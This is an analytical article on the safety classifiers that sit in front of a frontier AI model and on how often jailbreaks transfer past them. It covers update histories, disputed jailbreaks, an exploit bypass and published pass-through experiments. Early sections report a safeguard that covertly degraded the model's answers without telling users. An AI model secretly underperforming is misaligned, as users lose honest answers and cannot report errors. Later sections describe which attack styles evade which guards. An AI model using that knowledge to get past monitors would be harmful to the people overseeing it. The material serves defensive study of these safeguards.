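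Anthropic could have created the margin by lowering the threshold, as in this example, or by labelling borderline exchanges as harmful in the training data. It doesn't specify which in its descriptions of the margin, so outsiders can't tell whether widening it requires retraining the classifier.

The policy also depends on what other models can do. If a rival model becomes able to find a certain kind of vulnerability, the policy reclassifies finding it from high-risk to low-risk. The correct verdict on an exchange can therefore change even if nobody changes the gate or the model.

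### What Anthropic reported about each update

| Update | Policy | Training data | Weights | Threshold or margin | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June: frontier AI development | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 instead of a secretly weakened answer |
| 30 June: cybersecurity | Not stated | Not stated | Retrained | Not stated | Opus 4.8, as before |
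| 7 August: biology | Rewritten | New | Retrained | Narrower margin; threshold not stated | Opus 5 |
| 1 September: cybersecurity, for the new model Fable 5.1 | Now allows finding vulnerabilities in source code | Not stated | Not stated | Wider margin; threshold not stated | Opus 4.8, as of November |

None of these announcements included a version number for the gate. Anthropic presumably tracks versions internally, but customers can identify them only by the date and the name of the model.

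### From a hidden safeguard to a visible one

At launch, Anthropic notified users when the cybersecurity, biology or distillation classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8, but not when the safeguard on frontier AI development flagged a request. Fable still answered those flagged requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

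Many AI researchers and developers were furious. Anthropic apologised on 10 June and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, then revised the system card the next day.

The announced change affected what happens after the classifier flags a request. If the classifier still flagged the same requests, the gate version stayed the same. But Anthropic also warned that users might get more false positives as it refined the classifiers, so the decisions on some requests probably changed too. Anthropic published no new estimate to replace the 0.03% and no test results for the visible safeguard with the announcement.

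Anthropic may have changed the biology gate that week as well. Understanding AI's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. One question is weak evidence, but a public version number would have shown whether the gate had changed.

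### Two disputed jailbreaks

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but hadn't jailbroken Fable's safety systems. Getting past refusals is possible with nearly all language models, the company said, and doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It added that Fable hadn't produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no case of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

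Both sides could be right, because they used different definitions of a jailbreak. Pliny's screenshots are evidence about the model's refusals. They show that the gate failed only if they contain something it should have blocked, and psychological manipulation isn't one of the four areas the new classifiers cover. Fallback makes the screenshots harder to interpret, since an answer in a Fable conversation may come from Opus 4.8. Still, Anthropic was judging its own product with records that outsiders didn't have, and SecurityWeek reported no independent check of either account.

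The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June had much larger consequences. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security, according to Scientific American. The order barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

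Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique only allowed routine defensive work that the gate blocks as a safety margin.

The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little new help, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique could do. If a tester tries a bypass on easy vulnerabilities, the results will be easy to reproduce with other models, whatever the bypass could do on hard ones. The main question is whether the same technique would have let Fable find vulnerabilities that other models can't. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no such ability, but its announcement included no tests on harder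 targets. Even by Anthropic's own account, the gate had let through something the company wanted it to block.

Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 18 days between the order and its removal included negotiations and a government review, so they don't measure how long retraining takes. The ability to retrain the gate quickly didn't prevent the outage, because the order restricted who could use the models, and no classifier could immediately lift that restriction.

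The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the center's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong" but gave no figures from those tests. Anthropic's own figure, a block rate above 99%, applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The company didn't publish how many attempts this figure is based on or how well the classifier handles variations of the technique.

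Anthropic also didn't publish results for the new classifier on older attacks, some of which might get past it even though the launch version caught them. It didn't say how much more often the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging, so customers couldn't judge how disruptive the update was.

### A narrower biology gate

Fable 5 launched with a gate that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic knew most of them were harmless but didn't want to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

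Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the replacement on 7 August. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for feedback. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the constitution. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get answers to most questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

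This is the update that best supports the argument for releasing gates separately. The company changed its rules, built a new classifier from them and delivered a large improvement for users without announcing any change to the model. But fewer fallbacks don't prove that the new classifier is more accurate, because raising the old one's threshold would also have reduced them.

Suppose the old gate blocked 1,000 of 10,000 biology exchanges, including 19 of the 20 that were truly harmful, and Anthropic wants to cut the number blocked to 150. A better classifier might do this and still block 19 of the harmful exchanges. The old classifier with a higher threshold might block only 12 of them. Fallbacks drop by 85% either way, but the miss rate stays at 5% in the first case and rises to 40% in the second.

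Readers can't distinguish these cases unless Anthropic publishes the miss rates of both versions on the same harmful exchanges. Anthropic reported that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement included no miss rate and no results against jailbreaks. The outside experts' comments on the rules are valuable, but good rules don't guarantee that the classifier follows them.

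Anthropic brought the new classifier to its apps and its own developer platform on 6 August, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a while, two customers using Fable 5 could get different verdicts on the same biology question. The company's help page still lists the cloud services as waiting for the update, even though it now covers Fable 5.2 from November. The page may be out of date, so customers on those services can't tell from it which classifier is running.

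### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September and kept the biology safeguards of Fable 5, according to the new model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's help page lists 6 August as the date of the latest update to the biology classifier for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which suggests that all three models have used the same classifier. If the biology gate includes a probe, as the cybersecurity gate does, Anthropic probably had to retrain the probe for each model.

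The cybersecurity gate did change, and now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. These statements seem to conflict, since a wider margin should block more harmless requests.

This is probably because Anthropic changed what it counts. The Fable 5.1 card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", which leaves out harmless requests that fall within the margin. The June and August announcements had included those requests. An intended block on a harmless request annoys a programmer as much as an unintended one, so the new figure may not match what users experience. The card also reports internal and external attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak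 in the most severe category of its own scale.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes two products that share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The company had also expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can get Mythos for biology or cybersecurity work. Vetting helps because a penetration tester and a criminal can write the same request, and a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot tell them apart.

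By November, blocked requests about biology or frontier AI development fell back to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still fell back to Opus 4.8, plausibly because Opus 5 is better at hacking. Changing the fallback model doesn't create a new gate version, but it changes how much help a blocked attacker receives, so operators should record the fallback model alongside the gate version.

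### What to tell a blocked user

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended its hidden safeguard on security grounds. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and that the company could release it sooner.

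The argument has some merit. When a block is visible, attackers know that the attempt failed and can change the request until it succeeds. If the system secretly weakens its answers instead, attackers must work out whether a bad answer is due to the safeguard or a mistake by the model.

Honest users have the same difficulty. A researcher whom the safeguard flags by mistake may rely on a bad answer, and can't report an error they don't know about. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks so that it can correct its classifiers, and a hidden safeguard prevents those reports. The system card had also revealed that the safeguard existed, so it was not fully secret.

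The critics objected to different things. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run visible filters, though he found them frustrating. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Making the safeguard visible addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but not the objections to restricting AI research.

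A less drastic way to withhold information is to make all refusals look alike. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) is a study of layered safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. It recommends that services use the same format and response time for every refusal, so that users can't tell whether the input filter, the model or the output gate was responsible. The study's attack worked through the layers one at a time and relied on knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt. With that knowledge, it succeeded on 71% of requests in a set of clearly harmful questions.

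That result makes the recommendation reasonable, but it doesn't show how much uniform refusals would help. To measure that, the researchers would have to repeat the same attack on the same system with only this information withheld, and they report no such test in their summary.

Uniform refusals are much easier to justify than secretly weakened answers, because users know that the system has refused. The main objection comes from developers, who need to know why a request was blocked to respond sensibly. Anthropic tells them which policy area triggered the block, with a short explanation. If the request was blocked as an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the developer should reword the prompt. If it was blocked for cybersecurity reasons, the developer can send it to another model or apply for verified access.

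Anthropic's current design reveals more than the policy area. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a model refusal and a classifier block can carry the same stop reason, but the category field identifies the classifier responsible. The apps also reveal a classifier block by labeling the fallback answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Timing is another clue, since a block before any output looks different from one partway through a response.

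A service could avoid most of this conflict by naming the policy area in every refusal, including the model's own, while keeping secret which component refused. Honest developers mainly need to know which rule they ran into, whereas the layer-by-layer attack depends on knowing the component. The service would then have to offer fallback after the model's own refusals as well, since fallback would otherwise reveal that the classifier had refused. It would also have to delay its fastest blocks to match its slowest ones. Researchers who measure the gate could still get the full details under a private agreement.

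Anthropic instead tries to make probing expensive and easier to detect. It keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. Since September, it has also charged for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model produces any output. An attacker who sends thousands of attempts would notice the cost, but an honest user also pays when the classifier makes a mistake. Anthropic therefore charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives, such as biology and frontier AI development. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, which suggests that the cybersecurity gate still stops more harmless work than the others.

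## What it means for an attack to transfer from the model to the gate

In its reply to Pliny, Anthropic distinguished between getting past Fable 5's own refusals and getting past its gates. An attack that gets past the refusals may also get past the gates. If it does, and the attacker never practised on a gate, the attack has transferred from the model to the gate.

To make this exact, suppose an attacker starts with a harmful request q and, by experimenting on the primary model alone, turns it into an attack prompt x. The model answers x with a response y. The attack transfers if all of these hold:

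- The attacker had no feedback from the gate, or from a copy or stand-in for it, while developing x.
- The response y is a harmful answer to q.
- The gate passes y.

The transfer rate is

T = P(gate passes y | x is a model-only attack and y is a harmful answer to q).

This is a miss rate for one particular set of responses, the ones that successful model-only attacks produce.

The definition compares y with the original request q rather than the attack prompt x. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), the full paper on the layer-by-layer attack, grades responses this way. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, does too, because an attack can change the wording so much that x no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

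Researchers also have to decide whether to count transfer per response or per attack. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten responses to every attack prompt, then took the average harm score as the attack's strength and the highest score as its success. If five of ten responses are harmful and the gate passes one of the five, the transfer rate per response is 20%, but the attacker still gets a harmful answer. The simplest rule is to store one response per attack and have the gate score the same text the judge graded.

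### Other things people call transfer

| Name | What the attacker practises on | What the attack then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from model to gate | The primary model alone | Get its response past a gate the attacker never tried |
| Transfer from model to model | One language model | Make a different model give a harmful answer |
| Transfer from a stand-in gate | A copy or imitation of the gate | Get past the real gate |
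| Adaptive attack on both components | The guarded system itself | Work on that same system |

In most papers on jailbreaks, "transfer" means transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one prompt producing harmful behaviour in both an original model and a new one. For an attack to transfer to an output gate, the gate only has to misjudge harmful text that another model wrote. An attack could therefore work on every chatbot and still fail against a simple output gate. Cai and colleagues also use transfer between models for defence. Small models answer the prompt first, and a guard reads their drafts. If the jailbreak also works on the small models, the guard can catch it in their drafts before the large model runs.

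McKenzie and colleagues also use the word "transfer" for an attack that they developed with full access to an imitation of the guarded system. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests against the real system, which they hadn't used during development. Because they had developed the attack against other gates, the result doesn't measure transfer from model to gate.

A model-only attack can be written as A(q, M) and an adaptive one as A(q, D∘M), where D∘M is the model M with the defence D around it. This notation is adapted from *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's defence, a language model guesses what request could have led to the primary model's response, and the guess is then given to the primary model. If the primary model refuses the guessed request, the user gets a refusal.

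Wang and colleagues tested one automated attack method on Vicuna-13B with 50 harmful requests. Attacks developed against the model alone succeeded on 92% of requests without the defence and 6% with it. When the attacks were developed against the defended model, they succeeded on 44%. The 6% figure measures transfer, but it greatly understates how often a persistent attacker could get past the defence.

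### How the attack reaches the gate

An output-only gate never receives the attack prompt. If two attacks produce the same response, the gate has the same chance of passing it:

P(gate passes | x, y) = P(gate passes | y).

An attack can affect the gate only by changing what the model writes. Some attacks only get the model to answer, and the answer reads like any other set of harmful instructions. These attacks should transfer at about the gate's ordinary miss rate. Attacks that also change the language, format or vocabulary of the answer could transfer much more often.

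Phute and colleagues reported that their self-check worked about equally well regardless of the attack. That fits the prediction, though their test used hand-picked examples and probably left out some disguised responses.

An exchange gate reads the prompt along with the response, which helps it interpret a disguised answer but also exposes it to the attacker's wording. McKenzie and colleagues chose output-only gates because they worried that a jailbreak that fooled the input filter would also fool a gate reading the same prompt. When a guard model expected both texts, they left the prompt blank. Cunningham and colleagues chose exchange gates because attackers had disguised responses that could be understood only with the prompt. Compared with an output-only gate, an exchange gate should let through fewer disguised answers but more answers to prompts whose wording misleads classifiers as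 well as the model.

Some evidence suggests that attack prompts disturb guards. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models on a set of jailbreaks and found that the guards' stated confidence was generally less reliable for prompts than for responses. Angell and colleagues found that, across 20 open-weight models, strong jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. If an exchange gate comes from the same family as the primary model, the prompt may therefore mislead both for the same reason, though this is an inference, since the targets in that study were all chatbots. An operator could test it by scoring the same responses twice, once with the attack prompt and once with the request left blank.

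Anthropic's exchange gate did better in red-teaming, but that doesn't settle whether attacks on the model transfer to the gate, because the red teamers were attacking the guarded systems, so their attacks were adaptive.

A probe is exposed in yet another way, because the attack prompt changes the activations that the probe reads. What matters is which activations change. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, averaged a model's activations over 300 harmful requests and over 300 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction":

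v = (h̄_harmful − h̄_harmless) / ‖h̄_harmful − h̄_harmless‖.

The further a prompt's activations lie along the direction v, the more strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. The researchers used the same method at a later token to find a separate direction for refusal. They then measured three types of successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of attack | Harm signal at the end of the request | Harm signal during the response |
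|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Present, though the refusal signal is suppressed | Strong |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Strong |
| Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Moderate |

A probe that reads only the request should therefore miss many attacks of the last two types. A probe that keeps reading during the response should catch the first two types and have the most trouble with requests hidden in code. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a monitor that read the model's harm signal caught every attacked request even though the model had failed to refuse. A probe that mostly tracks refusal, like some that Mishra and colleagues tested, should do much worse.

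Chua and colleagues measured signals, not the decisions of a working gate. They also measured each attack type's response signal at the token where it peaked, so the signal might be weaker in a probe that averages over many tokens.

### The transfer rate and its baseline

If 500 model-only attacks succeed on the unguarded model and 60 of the responses pass the gate, the transfer rate is 60 / 500 = 12%. The attacks may not have affected the gate's decisions, since every gate misses some harmful text.

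The operator therefore needs a baseline, a set of comparable harmful responses obtained without an attack. One way to get them is to put the same requests plainly to a version of the model without safety training. Suppose the gate passes 10 of 500 such responses, or 2%. The attacks then account for the difference:

12% − 2% = 10 percentage points.

About 10 of the 60 responses would have passed anyway, and about 50 passed because of something the attacks changed. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 13 points. It would be wider if the 500 attacks reused the same few requests.

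The baseline should use the same requests that the attacks succeeded on, because a gate's miss rate can vary by topic. Suppose the gate misses 20% of plainly written advice on fraud and 1% of plainly written weapons instructions. If the attacks succeed only on fraud requests, they will show a transfer rate of 20% even if they have no effect on the gate. Compared with a baseline made up mostly of weapons instructions, they would look very effective. The baseline should also come from the same model, or one as close to it as possible, because models write differently and a gate may classify some models' responses more accurately than others'.

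The 12% is the share of harmful text that gets through the gate when these attacks beat the model. The operator can use the 10-point difference from the baseline to choose a repair. With a baseline of 2%, the gate needs training on the kind of text that these attacks produce. If the baseline had been 11%, the gate would need to get better at recognising harmful text in general. The difference can also be negative, for example if an attack leaves odd formatting in the response that makes the gate more likely to block it.

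### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker wraps a request in a story to get past the model's refusals, and the gate fails to flag the answer because it reads like fiction. This still counts as transfer even though the attacker never thought about the gate, because the definition depends on what feedback the attacker had, not on what the attacker intended.

Such accidents are plausible. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. People gave the story versions the same labels as the originals, but the story style raised one safety classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard's miss rate fell from 4% to 2%, so the same attack might transfer to one gate and not to another. The researchers separately tested additions designed to fool the classifiers, two of which made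 WildGuard miss every harmful response. Those results don't belong in a transfer rate, because the changes targeted the classifier.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a model can avoid refusing and still provide nothing useful. If the model answers a weapons request with "gather the materials and assemble them carefully", the response is too vague to be a harmful answer to q. The gate is right to pass it, and it belongs in neither the 500 nor the 60.

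A lenient judge can badly distort the transfer rate. Suppose a judge counts 500 responses as successful attacks, but 100 of them are vague, and the gate passes 40 of the vague responses and 20 of the other 400. The transfer rate is 12% with the vague responses included and 5% without them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, found that judges based on GPT-4 overestimated attack success by 27% on average. They sort responses into five categories and count only "Successful" ones as successes, with a separate "Unhelpful" category for fragmentary or superficial answers.

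Under the StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, a judge records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the response is, each from 1 to 5. When unsure, the judge is supposed to choose the higher rating, so some vague answers may still score well. McKenzie and colleagues count only responses with the maximum score. Under any rubric, the gate can't also be the judge, because it would block every response it labeled harmful and the transfer rate would be zero by construction.

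Careful reviewers may disagree on how to label a dual-use answer, such as an explanation of how a known software flaw works, which can help a defender or an attacker. Liu and colleagues settle disagreements by a majority vote among five graduate students, but the resulting label doesn't show how close the vote was. McKenzie and colleagues avoid most of the problem in one of their two test sets by using only requests that have no plausible harmless purpose, though this leaves out many of the cases that are hardest for a gate.

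A better option is to report the rate with and without the disputed responses. If reviewers disagree on 40 of the 500, and 25 of those 40 passed the gate, the rate is 60 / 500 = 12% with them and 35 / 460 = 7.6% without them. The baseline should be reported both ways too. When the gate enforces a written policy, reviewers should apply that policy rather than their own idea of harm, or the rate will count their objections to the policy as mistakes by the gate.

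**An attack tuned on an older gate version.** Suppose an attacker practised against text gate 7 and the operator now runs text gate 8. The attacker has never had feedback from gate 8, but gate 7 is a very good stand-in for it, so this is an adaptive attack that may carry over to gate 8. A high success rate would suggest that the update left an old weakness in place. It wouldn't show that attacks tuned only on the model get past gate 8.

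This case is probably common, because people often develop jailbreaks on public chatbots that already have gates. Testers who take attacks from the internet usually can't know what feedback the inventors had, so they should list such attacks separately as of unknown origin.

### How a low success rate can hide a high transfer rate

The overall success rate of model-only attacks is the share that get a harmful answer from the model multiplied by the transfer rate. Suppose testers try 10,000 attacks on each of two systems. In the first, the model gives 20 harmful answers and the gate passes 18. In the second, the model gives 2,000 and the gate also passes 18. Both systems fail 0.18% of the time, but the transfer rates are 90% and 0.9%. The first system's low failure rate comes almost entirely from its model, because its gate blocks very little. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on that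 model 20% of the time, and the harmful answers resemble the earlier ones, about 1,800 of the next 10,000 attacks will get past both the model and the gate.

Wang and colleagues' results contain a small real example. They showed GPT-3.5 each request along with its own response, had it rate the response for harm, and blocked the responses it rated harmful. They tested this check with two attacks that other researchers had designed for open models, both of which needed access to those models' internal calculations.

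| What the attacker could see on the open models | Success without the check | Success with the check | Implied transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (how small changes to the prompt affect the model's output) | 3 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 100% |
| Probabilities of the next token | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 11% |

The check stopped none of the first attack's successes and most of the second's, although the overall success rates of 6% and 4% make it look about equally good against both. The two rows used different versions of GPT-3.5, and the implied rates assume that the check only removed successes and that no new ones appeared. The first row also has only three successes. Even if all three transferred, the true transfer rate could plausibly be as low as 29%, so this row is a reason to collect more successful attacks before trusting the check.

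## What experiments show about transfer to the gate

In 2025, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the same attacks against one model with six different guards and again with no guard at all. An experiment like this gives two success rates for each attack, and dividing them gives a pass-through ratio:

pass-through ratio = success rate with the guard / success rate without it.

The ratio equals the transfer rate if the output gate is the only thing that changed between the two runs, the attacker had no feedback from the gate, and each attack produced a single response. Experiments often break one of these conditions, so their results need careful interpretation.

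### Three attacks on six guarded systems

McKenzie and colleagues guarded Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with six guards, using each as both an input filter and an output gate. Four were published guard models. The other two were ordinary chat models, Google's Gemma 2 and a smaller Qwen3, which the researchers turned into classifiers by few-shot prompting. They gave each model written instructions and a few labelled examples, asked it whether a new text was harmful, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score.

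Other researchers had designed the three attacks for unguarded models, and none of the attacks used feedback from the guards. In the random-change attack, McKenzie and colleagues prompted the model to disguise its answers to try to fool the output gate, but this still counts as a model-only attack because it used no feedback. Each attack made many attempts at each request (40 for the persuasion attack) and counted as successful on that request if any attempt succeeded.

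The general test set has 313 requests on topics such as disinformation and illegal goods. The other set, ClearHarm, contains only requests that are impossible to fulfil without giving information that could cause severe harm. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Test set and attack | No guard | Gemma 2 (prompted) | Qwen3 (prompted) | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
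|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, persuasion | 65 | 12 | 33 | 24 | 41 | 47 | 57 |
| General, template | 76 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| General, random changes | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ClearHarm, persuasion | 99 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 64 | 77 | 84 |
| ClearHarm, template | 100 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 42 | 28 |
| ClearHarm, random changes | 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The prompted Gemma 2 stopped every attack on ClearHarm. It outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same base model to filter harmful content. On ClearHarm, the persuasion attack still succeeded on most requests against each of the two Llama Guards and WildGuard, and WildGuard had no effect on the template attack.

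Gemma 2 had some help from its prompt, which includes an instruction to ignore any framing the user supplies. The harmful example in the prompt is a request presented as an academic exercise, which looks a lot like the disguise used in the persuasion attack. The other two attacks resemble the example less, but Gemma 2 stopped those as well.

The researchers also set very strict thresholds for all six systems, so that each refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of traffic. With thresholds that a real product could use, the guards would have let more attacks through.

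### Why dual-use requests were harder to block

Gemma 2 failed only on the general set, where the persuasion attack still succeeded on 12% of requests. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that dual use is the reason. Many requests in that set have a harmless reading, whereas ClearHarm requests rarely do. Persuasive wording emphasizes the harmless reading, so the request looks benign and the answer reads like responsible advice even though it contains harmful information.

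This explanation fits the two prompted classifiers, which did much better on ClearHarm. At first sight it doesn't fit the Llama Guards and WildGuard, since the persuasion attack succeeded more often against them on ClearHarm than on the general set. But the attack also succeeded more often with no guard, on 99% of requests instead of 65%. The pass-through ratios hardly moved:

| Guard | General set | ClearHarm |
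|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 88% | 85% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 65% |

When the requests were clearly harmful, these three guards were not noticeably worse at stopping the persuasion attack, but they were no better either, which is still a problem. By contrast, WildGuard's ratio for the template attack went from 5% to 100%.

### Why this isn't a result about output gates

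Each system had an input filter in front of the model. If that filter blocks an attack, the model never writes an answer for the output gate to check. Gemma 2's zeros could therefore come entirely from its input filter.

The high pass-through ratios are more informative. Removing the input filter could only have let more attacks through, so Llama Guard 4's output gate on its own would have had a ratio of at least 85% for the persuasion attack on ClearHarm. The experiment therefore gives a useful lower bound on the ratios for the weak gates, but very little information about the strong one.

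One example in the paper gives separate scores for Gemma 2's two classifiers. The persuasion attack got the model to answer a request about chemical weapons. The input filter scored the request 0.9998, against a threshold of 0.047, and the output gate scored the answer 0.996, against a threshold of 0.011. Either classifier alone would have stopped this attack, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often each would stop such attacks.

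The repeated attempts are another problem, because a gate that misses few responses can still fail on most requests. Suppose an output gate misses 5% of harmful responses, and 20 of the 40 attempts at a request produce one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful response gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Either problem makes it impossible to compute a transfer rate from this study.

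### Building the gate from private material

When McKenzie and colleagues adapted their attack to the Gemma 2 system, it succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests with feedback from the pipeline and on 33% when they prepared it on a stand-in. They advise developers to make refusals look alike and to build gates that differ from anything an attacker can practise on. A developer could fine-tune the gate on private data or start from a pretrained model that isn't public. They also advise against releasing models closely related to the gate, whether as open weights or through moderation services.

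OpenAI has done some of what they warn against by publishing gpt-oss-safeguard, which resembles the safety reasoner in its own products. The release also benefits other developers, so it involves a trade-off.

The advice is sensible, but the study offers only indirect evidence for it. The stand-in used Qwen3, while the target used a different company's model, Gemma 2, with a much longer prompt. A third of the requests still succeeded, so using a different model family clearly isn't enough to prevent transfer. The researchers didn't test a gate built on private data. A true outsider's success rate might be slightly lower than 33%, because the researchers chose their best candidates by checking them against the target's own classifiers.

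### Guards on the output side alone

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested guards at each stage separately. They tried 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five effective ones of different kinds. They then ran these five against each defence, using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that still give in to many attacks. For each guard, they report the average percentage by which it reduced attack success. Subtracting that from 100% gives an average pass-through ratio:

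| Output guard | Pass-through ratio |
|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% |
| Llama Guard | 33% |
| GuardReasoner | 33% |
| WildGuard | 29% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | 16% |
| All four | 12% |

These figures come fairly close to a transfer rate because Luo and Han picked attacks that had succeeded on undefended models, and the guard was the only defence. But they counted an attack on a request as successful if any attempt worked, and allowed up to 80 queries, so the rate per response is probably lower. An average over five attacks can also hide one that gets through nearly every time.

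A second guard helped, but 16% of attacks still passed both Llama Guard and WildGuard. If the two had missed attacks independently, about 10% would have passed both (0.33 × 0.29), which suggests that they tend to miss the same attacks. Going from two guards to four removed only another 4 percentage points. Each guard alone also lowered the models' scores on a test of everyday instructions by 4% to 8%.

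All of these guards read the request along with the response, so they are exchange gates. WildGuard did better as an input filter, with a pass-through ratio of 20%. With these well-known attacks, the strange wording of the prompt was probably a stronger clue than the harmful material in the response.

In Luo and Han's pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, the attacks almost never succeeded, which left hardly anything for a guard to stop, and this difficulty will only get worse. They did test their recommended combinations on two small newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and attack success fell by 85% to 100%. But every combination included an input filter, so the results don't isolate the effect of output gates.

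### Counting the responses that get through

The most useful numbers for estimating transfer come from *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new input filter and, for comparison, also tests three published guards on responses. Some of the attacks used a fixed list of prompts, and others used prompts that a program had tuned on the primary model. Neither kind of attack adapted to the guard.

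The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the published percentages converted into counts.

| Attack | Prompts | Harmful answers with no guard | Passed Llama Guard | Passed WildGuard | Passed GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected from the internet | 1,000 | 78 | 61 (78%) | 21 (27%) | 23 (29%) |
| Prompts tuned using the model's internals | 100 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) |
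| Requests in Bengali | 315 | 14 | 13 (93%) | 11 (79%) | 7 (50%) |
| Conversations of several turns | 600 | 136 | 135 (99%) | 126 (93%) | 103 (76%) |

The second row most closely matches the definition of a model-only attack, but it has only 13 successes. The same attack on Vicuna-13B produced 89 harmful answers, and Llama Guard let 42 of them through, a transfer rate of 47% (95% confidence interval roughly 37% to 57%). The internet prompts fit the definition less well because their inventors may have tested them on chatbots that already had gates.

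These rates vary with the model being filtered. On the same internet prompts, WildGuard let through 27% of Llama-3's harmful answers but only 8% (20 of 257) of Qwen2.5-7B's.

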